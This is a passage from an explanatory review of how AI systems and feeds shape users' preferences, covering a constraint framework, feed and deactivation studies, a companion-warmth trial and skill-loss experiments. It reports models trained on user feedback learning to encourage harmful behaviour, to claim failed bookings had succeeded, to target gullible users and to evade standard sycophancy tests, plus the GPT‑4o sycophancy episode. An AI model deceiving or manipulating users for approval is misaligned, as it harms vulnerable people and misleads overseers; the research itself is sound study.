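In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that a standard which nearly always recommends inaction has little practical use. They think influence is normal and unavoidable, and propose limiting how it happens. In their model, a person's preferences have layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, over a sequence of events, $\tau$. Its policy must meet five constraints.

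| Constraint | What it limits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction, at the end, with what happened | $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ |
| Bounded influence | How fast and how far preferences move from a baseline | $\Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}$ at each step, and $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B$ |
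| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences | Expected error never rises from one step to the next |
| Empowerment | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants | No formula given |

Each $D$ measures conflict or dissatisfaction, and each $\varepsilon$ is the amount the designer will tolerate. The factor $\gamma$ can give later conflicts less weight. The term $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline, and $B$ is the limit on total influence.

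The endorsement constraint uses the preferences the person has at the end, $\theta_T$. It rules out some bad outcomes, since the disillusioned news reader would reject the clickbait, and Derek, if he is still a poet when asked, would reject the poetry. But if the system converts Bob and keeps showing him conspiracy theories, he will be delighted with how things went, so his dissatisfaction is zero and the policy satisfies the constraint. Final reward has the same weakness. A constraint is safer than an objective because the system gains nothing by making Bob even more enthusiastic, but the system can still satisfy it by changing a person into someone who is content with the outcome.

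The other constraints therefore have to protect Bob. Inner coherence might not protect him, since his wants, identity and values could all change together and end up in perfect agreement. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories are false and he believes them. Bounded influence could also protect him. If the distance between natural and influenced Bob is set at 1, he is that far from the do-nothing baseline after each of three steps. The total is 3, so a budget of 2 would rule the policy out.

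The same budget would also stop the personal trainer from nudging Diana, whose numbers are the same as Bob's. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. If the baseline for Diana is a human trainer who would also have nudged her, her distance from it is zero and the budget allows the nudges. The moral difference between the two cases then depends entirely on which baseline the designer chooses.

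The year-long campaign to talk Ruth out of Spanish is harder to rule out, because the campaigner said nothing false, worked slowly, and left her with consistent goals that she endorsed. Only the total budget or the empowerment constraint could exclude it. A budget small enough to prevent the campaign might also prevent an assistant from helping someone come to love classical music.

Kanwal and Tran offer their formulas as a sketch and leave the measures, tolerances and baselines open. They acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is inadequate when that development is harmful, as in addiction. Their constraints still require a designer to write down judgements that would otherwise stay hidden in the training data, but nobody has yet shown that a developer could measure the quantities in the formulas in real users.

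### Training on simulated users

These examples show what the best policy would be, but not whether training would find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small language model its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama on the replies rated highest and lowest, using a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down per reply.

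They created 128,000 opening situations of four types:

- **Therapy.** A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and likes replies that support it. The model learned to encourage the behaviour and even to give advice on how to do it.
- **Booking.** The model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.
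- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
- **Politics.** A user's question reveals an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

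Real users wouldn't all reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with a mixed population. Most users rated the model sensibly, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, could be won over by harmful replies. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model didn't need to be told that these users were gullible, as other differences between the groups also produced the effect.

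Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, though, this filtering led the model to stop lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

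Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy test, so a developer who relied on the standard tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The experiment only partly fits Carroll and colleagues' theory. In the therapy and politics tests, users already had the desire or opinion the model encouraged, so it could raise its score without changing what they wanted. In the booking test, it exploited what users couldn't see. The advice test is the closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what people did and their later ratings reflected the result. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that people who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated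 the model more highly, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

The experiment also didn't test long horizons, since conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and the behaviour didn't get significantly worse. But the results do show that a short horizon does little to prevent flattery or lying when either is rewarded immediately.

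The users were all simulated, and repeatedly deploying such models to collect real users' ratings would have raised ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite a related study by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. They also argue that, given the 2% result, it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic, since a few susceptible people are enough. Their argument is persuasive as long as the model can recognise those people.

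A follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), studies training for empathetic conversation, where some users want validation and others don't, but the model usually can't see which. When the model could see users' traits, it targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. When the traits are hidden, it can't single anyone out, and earlier theory predicts that it will learn a compromise between the types of user. In this setting, the model becomes more willing to endorse what any user has done, so hiding users' traits spreads the problem instead of removing it.

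### The GPT‑4o update

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, in which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward and the model became sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

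According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Besides the ratings, these included better use of memory and fresher data. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. A model that remembers its user has the kind of information the simulated therapist used to identify susceptible people, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT‑4o targeted anyone this way.

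The checks before launch were unlikely to stop the sycophantic model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The trial with real users recorded thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people like being flattered, a flattering model does well on both. OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would block launches over problems of behaviour or personality even when the trial figures looked good.

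In this episode, a system adapted to what users reward. The update was live for only a few days, and the episode doesn't show that users' preferences changed. It is good evidence for the first step of Carroll and colleagues' argument, that ratings can favour replies people wouldn't endorse, but little evidence for the later steps, in which the person changes too.

Tests for sycophancy also depend on how it is defined. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of preference training, defines it as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. This is precise enough to measure, but the GPT‑4o update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which needn't involve a false belief. A model could pass a test based on this definition and still encourage someone to send a furious email.

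The more recent *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report by a team improving chatbots already in public use, tested models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these models mostly agreed with the team's main reward model, but they proved unsuitable as direct training targets. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the predictors learned to favour flattery. The share of positive ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a predictor could score well by predicting from the type of conversation rather than from the reply itself.

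Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, so the predictors scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. An assistant trained directly on those scores would have been less likely to ask Ruth why she was taking the class. The team now uses the predictions only as additional scores when it ranks candidate replies and selects the best ones for training.

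## What studies of feeds and chatbots have found

Clicks, thumbs-ups and viewing time are evidence of momentary preferences. To learn whether a system that collects this evidence also serves people's purposes or well-being, researchers have to measure those separately, preferably in the same people. A few studies have done this with social media feeds, AI companions and general-purpose chatbots.

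### Tweets people react to and tweets they want

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that hid the page while recording the first ten tweets the ranking had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

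People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts might want an angry feed. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one shows what the ranking added to that choice.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
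| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), users with the algorithmic feed loaded about 700 more tweets, and liked, reposted or commented on about 20 more. The engagement ranking was clearly better when judged by behaviour, but by what people said they wanted, it was only slightly better overall and was worse for political tweets. It also made readers both angrier and happier.

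Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and they left readers happier. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell greatly and people saw no more tweets from their own side.

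Nobody used this third feed, and the researchers could fill it only from about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen. With millions of tweets to pick from, the result might be quite different. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their quick survey judgments of one tweet after another are still momentary preferences, although the researchers treat them as more reflective than clicks.

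A person's general values are closer to something she would endorse. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a slightly negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

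Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but this tendency was much weaker for replies, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't fit theirs. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes may be shown more of them. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. A mismatch also isn't always a failure, since someone who values caring may have good reason to read and answer posts that lack it.

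### Six months with a different ranking

These audits recorded what the feeds contained at one time, so they couldn't show what happens to people who live with a different feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this with 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension rearranged the participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives:

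- promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning
- doing the same while demoting insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats
- replacing them with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties
- adding news from credible sources across the political spectrum

Averaged over the five alternatives, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

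If the companies had judged the new rankings only by use, X would have had a reason to adopt them and Facebook a reason to reject them, though users of neither platform became noticeably better or worse off. Users had worse experiences mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news and unwelcome opinions are unpleasant to read, and that the new posts may have replaced ones people valued. Users might still endorse a less pleasant feed if it kept them informed, but they didn't score better on a test of news knowledge, even when the ranking added news.

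The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so rearranging a few minutes of desktop reading may be too small a change to affect well-being. Many participants also skipped the later surveys, and only 3,739 people answered the last one, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

### Leaving Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a stronger test by removing the feed altogether. In the randomised experiment reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, they paid some American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They became less politically polarised and knew less about the news. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly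 enough to move someone from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

After four weeks without Facebook, participants used it much less than the control group and put a lower monetary value on it. Economists often estimate the benefit of a free service by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that such figures may overstate the benefit, because a month without Facebook lowered them.

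This is close to Elster's suggestion of letting people try an alternative before asking what they prefer. But it doesn't settle which valuation to believe. People may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected, in which case the later valuation rests on better information. Or they may have lost a habit, or lost touch with the groups that made Facebook useful to them. If being well informed about politics is a capability worth counting, the experiment also shows well-being and capability moving in different directions.

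Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), they compared people who deactivated for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Both improvements were somewhat smaller than the one found in 2018.

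All three effects are averages among people willing to deactivate for money. The participants also knew they had left and may have expected to feel better. Because their friends stayed online, the experiments can't show what would happen if everybody left at once. Still, well-being improved each time people gave up something they would otherwise have chosen to use every day. This is good evidence that people can choose to use something that lowers their well-being, even if the average effect is small.

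### Giving people measured doses of friendliness

Someone who deactivates Facebook gives up its good and bad features together, but researchers can change one feature of a chatbot and leave the rest mostly unchanged. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how relationship-seeking a language model's behavior was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, talks about itself and expresses personal interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

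The model was Llama‑3.1‑70B. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a *steering vector* $v$, on thousands of pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations $a$ at one layer of the model:

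$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ controls how warm the model is. The model behaves normally at $\lambda = 0$, and is warmest at +1 and coldest at −1. The trial used these three values as well as −0.5 and +0.5. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as $\lambda$ rose, and no less coherent.

Instructing a model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but a user could then tell the model to stop. When simulated users asked for a change of manner mid-conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score changed by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions changed by about four points.

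Increasing the vector's dose made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than in the main trial. Some of the apparent effect of warmth could therefore be an effect of agreeing with people.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 began the conversations and about 91% stayed to the end. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person's dose, the topic (personal matters or government policy), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

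### Liking it less and missing it more

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and how helpful their model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a relationship-seeking model rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a relationship-avoiding model rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people finding the relationship-seeking models less engaging, and the rest from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. Helpfulness ratings for the two kinds of model hardly differed at any stage.

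Preference training usually compares responses within a single session. A developer who compared the two kinds of model this way would therefore have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm one a month later.

The researchers tested five doses and found that people liked the model best at about +0.5, and less at +1. Testing only the two extremes would have underestimated the appeal of moderate warmth. The researchers also scored 100 other language models for relationship-seeking. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, not far below the most appealing level.

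Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad because that week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call *separation distress*. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. It also grew over the month, while people's sense that the model understood them declined. By the end, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100.

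None of this made a detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health, which the researchers scored by combining standard questionnaires on well-being, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The estimated difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold models was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the one from six weeks off Facebook is unlikely in either direction. Mood right after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with the warm models, but this advantage also faded.

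In research on rats, Berridge had separated wanting a reward from enjoying it, and Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in each participant. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by separation distress, then estimated whether each rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
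| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers worry about the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency forming. The 23% is a share of all participants, including those with the coldest models. Relationship-seeking models produced about four more such people per hundred than relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was about nine per hundred between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

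"Dependency" seems too strong a word for what the trial measured. The researchers sorted people by the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly was grouped with someone in real trouble. Sadness rose on average in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. People can feel sad at the end of a holiday they had begun to tire of. Because the researchers paid participants to keep to a schedule, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have gone back to the model against their better judgement.

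The trial does give good evidence that a single design choice, randomly assigned to each person, raised attachment and the wish for more AI companionship without improving emotional or social health, and that the initial appeal of that choice had mostly faded within a month.

### Why one session and twenty are hard to compare

Everyone in this trial talked to some version of the model, so comparing warm and cold models can't show how a month of conversations compares with hardly any. The researchers therefore ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had one session with the AI and answered another survey about a month later.

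The researchers randomly assigned people within each trial to a warm or cold model, so the two groups were alike on average at the start, and later differences between them are due to the model or to chance. But they didn't randomly assign people to the trials themselves. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be lonelier, more curious about AI or more in need of money than people who sign up for a single conversation. The longer trial also involved far more surveys and more contact with the researchers, and any of these differences could affect the results.

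At the end of the month-long trial, the researchers said they were about to shut down the servers and let participants choose between saying goodbye to their AI and leaving immediately. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% of participants did it, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in this group as among people who had had only one session. The difference may be because twenty conversations made people more attached, or because the longer trial attracted people who were more prone to attachment.

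The same caution applies to the wish for future companionship, which warmth raised in the month-long trial but did not clearly affect in the other. Each result is causal, but attributing the difference between them to repeated exposure assumes that the two groups would have responded alike to the same treatment. That is plausible, since both came from the same pool of volunteers, but the trials didn't test it.

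Participants who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about policy. To find out whether personal conversations did harm or just less good, the researchers compared both groups with the single-session participants. The policy group had better emotional health than the single-session participants, while the personal group had about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations did no harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. The comparison between the personal and policy groups is causal, but this explanation is much less secure because it relies on comparing the two trials.

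### Three ways an assistant could mislead someone about her own life

A third of the participants in the month-long trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of ordinary use in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic and other institutions.

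The researchers wanted to know whether the conversations left people *situationally disempowered*. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences, so values in this sense are close to reflectively endorsed purposes.

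This concept of disempowerment differs from the capability approach. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS has lost a skill, but he is not disempowered in this sense as long as he still sees his situation accurately and acts on his values. Deferring to someone, as patients do with doctors, is not disempowering in itself either. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about his illness. That creates a *potential* for disempowerment, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would think is best for himself.

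A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured potential. They distinguished three kinds.

| Kind of potential | How it arises | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to believe something false | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | The user says she trusts only its ethical guidance |
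| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions or actions that involve her values to the assistant | She hands over many decisions in several parts of her life |

One language model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

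The rates varied greatly by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The 8% isn't directly comparable with the 0.076% because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds.

Reality distortion potential arose more often from the assistant agreeing with what the user already believed than from made-up facts. In some conversations, it told people who thought they were under surveillance that ordinary glitches and coincidences were proof of it. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, or wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send word for word. People usually asked for these replies and seldom objected, so the assistant was giving them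 what they wanted at the moment, often for hours.

The ratings are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. When something occurs once in 1,300 conversations, misjudging even a small share of ordinary conversations can greatly change its estimated frequency. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

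The method could also miss cases that build up slowly, since it examined each conversation separately. Each of Ruth's nightly requests for the answers to her Spanish exercises would look like routine homework help.

### Evidence of regret

The researchers also found signs that reality distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of conversations, and action distortion in 0.018%. Some people adopted a conspiracy theory that the assistant had encouraged, then ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. Others sent a message the assistant had written, regretted it immediately, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

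People who had sent someone else's words often disowned what they had done, but most of those who had come to believe something false did not, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. A test of endorsement that asks people whether they regret a conversation would therefore find many in the first group but miss most of the second.

The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. They think their figures are probably too low overall, because people who regret following advice have little reason to return to the conversation and say so. That is likely, though mistakes by the rating model could also have made the figures too high.

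### Ratings of the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this was true of each kind of distortion. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, and these signs often included expressions of regret.

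So people gave conversations lower ratings when they noticed that something had gone wrong, but not when they had come to believe something false. Training a model on these ratings could discourage the first kind of failure and encourage the second. The GPT‑4o update had already shown that training on thumbs-up ratings might favour flattery, and these results are evidence that people also approve of conversations with more serious failures.

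The higher ratings don't show that people liked these conversations because of the potential for distortion. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Someone in distress may be grateful for any answer that is kind, and people who rate conversations are not typical. But the researchers found the same pattern across different topics, so a tendency to give higher ratings when talking about relationships doesn't fully explain it.

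The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models in May 2025, but it was gradual, and the researchers couldn't separate the models' influence from changes in who left ratings or how much people confided.

However, developers don't usually train a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model (Anthropic's term is "preference model") that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the assistant to make a personal decision, and kept the 360 that most often produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

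The test used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model picks its favourite from $N$ replies. A larger $N$ gives its tastes more influence over the result. Suppose each reply independently has a probability $p$ of being disempowering. The chance that the chosen reply is disempowering is then

$$p^N \text{ if the chooser always avoids such replies,} \quad 1-(1-p)^N \text{ if it always seeks them,}$$

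and simply $p$ if it is indifferent. With $p = 0.5$ and four replies to choose from, these chances are about 6%, 94% and 50%.

Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent chooser, with the share of disempowering replies changing little as $N$ increased. Training an assistant with this model therefore wouldn't strongly push it towards such replies, which is a better result than the thumbs data might have suggested. But the training wouldn't remove them either, even though Anthropic had trained the preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

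The researchers selected artificial prompts for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The judging model also sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, and sometimes passed advice only because the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Whether people stood by the change

None of these researchers asked people, some time after a system had changed what they wanted, whether they were glad of the change. The audits of Twitter ended before anyone could have changed much. The Claude study looked at single conversations, so it could detect regret only if users felt it quickly and chose to mention it. The closest evidence is that people valued Facebook less after a month away, but that is a judgment of Facebook and doesn't show whether they approved of how their own wants had changed.

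The chatbot studies also did not test what people could do without the assistant. Someone who has sent fifty messages that Claude wrote may have learned how to talk to his girlfriend or become less able to do it alone. The transcripts don't show which happened, and the people in the companion trial never had to do a task unaided.

The companion trial is the most frustrating case, because it came close to testing whether people welcomed a change in what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues asked about people's interest in AI companionship before and after the month-long trial, and at the end asked whether they thought it had changed. Over 93% said they had enjoyed taking part, but people can enjoy a study without welcoming a stronger wish for an AI companion. A shy man might be pleased to have found company that he had been too embarrassed to try, much as Diana was glad of her trainer's nudges.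 Another might have been appalled before the trial by what he wanted after it, as natural Bob would have been. Both would have moved the average in the same direction, so the average can't show whether people welcomed the change.

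## How to evaluate an AI system by more than approval

To find out whether an assistant is good for Ruth, a developer could ask her to rate its answers, ask her again months later, measure her well-being, or test her Spanish without the assistant. These results can conflict, and a developer who cares about only one of them can usually improve it without helping her.

### Ratings now and ratings later

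Immediate ratings record which answers people like on first reading. They are inexpensive to collect and catch faults that users can see, such as a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work, but they miss false claims that users believe and harms that appear later. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adds that people often vote after very little interaction, and that a single vote doesn't show what they liked. Developers can raise these ratings by making the system flatter users, and undisclosed private testing can distort public rankings based on them.

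A developer can wait a few months and then ask users whether they are glad of what the assistant did or regret it. By then, someone who sent a message the assistant wrote knows how the recipient took it. But people can't regret a harm they haven't noticed, and most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief never disowned it.

Delayed surveys are also easy to bias. Suppose 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users leave and would give it 2 stars, while the 700 who stay would give it 4.5. A company that surveys only current users will report 4.5, although the average for everyone is 3.75. A company could also raise its score by making the last session before the survey especially pleasant, since the end of an experience has a large effect on how people remember it.

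### Well-being scales

Researchers can randomly assign people to have access to a system or not, and give both groups a well-being questionnaire. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) describes one from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program that covers mood, life satisfaction, whether people find what they do worthwhile, and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later.

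Such scales can detect harm that users wouldn't trace to the product. But one product usually has a small effect on a person's life as a whole, so a trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, researchers need roughly $16/d^2$ people in each group. Six weeks away from Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small takes about 4,400 people per group. A smaller trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that a product is harmless.

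A developer could inflate survey results by questioning people just after an enjoyable conversation, or by building an AI companion that lowers their expectations of life.

### What people can do when the assistant is gone

A skills test compares what people can do with the system and without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. One group could ask GPT‑5 for help with a series of problems. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given the model the solutions, so these participants only had to type "answer?". The control group had no AI help at any stage. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

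| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, control group | Skipped (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants reach three. When they used a pretest instead, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

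In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They randomly varied how much it cost to request AI help, and people asked for it more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their scores with help overestimated how well they could do alone.

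A third study, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm. Participants used AI on a work task and then answered questions about it unaided. Less educated participants did modestly better than similar people who had worked without AI. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so it helped to have seen a good answer, whereas Liu and colleagues gave people new problems. The two results are compatible, and Ruth's case is closer to Liu's study because she will need to say things in Spanish that weren't in her homework.

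All three studies tested people soon after they had used the AI, so they can't show how long any effect lasts. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier trials that are closer to ordinary study. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that practising maths with GPT‑4 made high-school students worse at doing it unaided, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. André Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

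A skills test doesn't measure whether users wanted to learn the skill. A developer could also raise users' scores on tests taken without AI by coaching them for the test, or by making the system refuse to help people who just want a job done.

### London and Heidari's model of benefit

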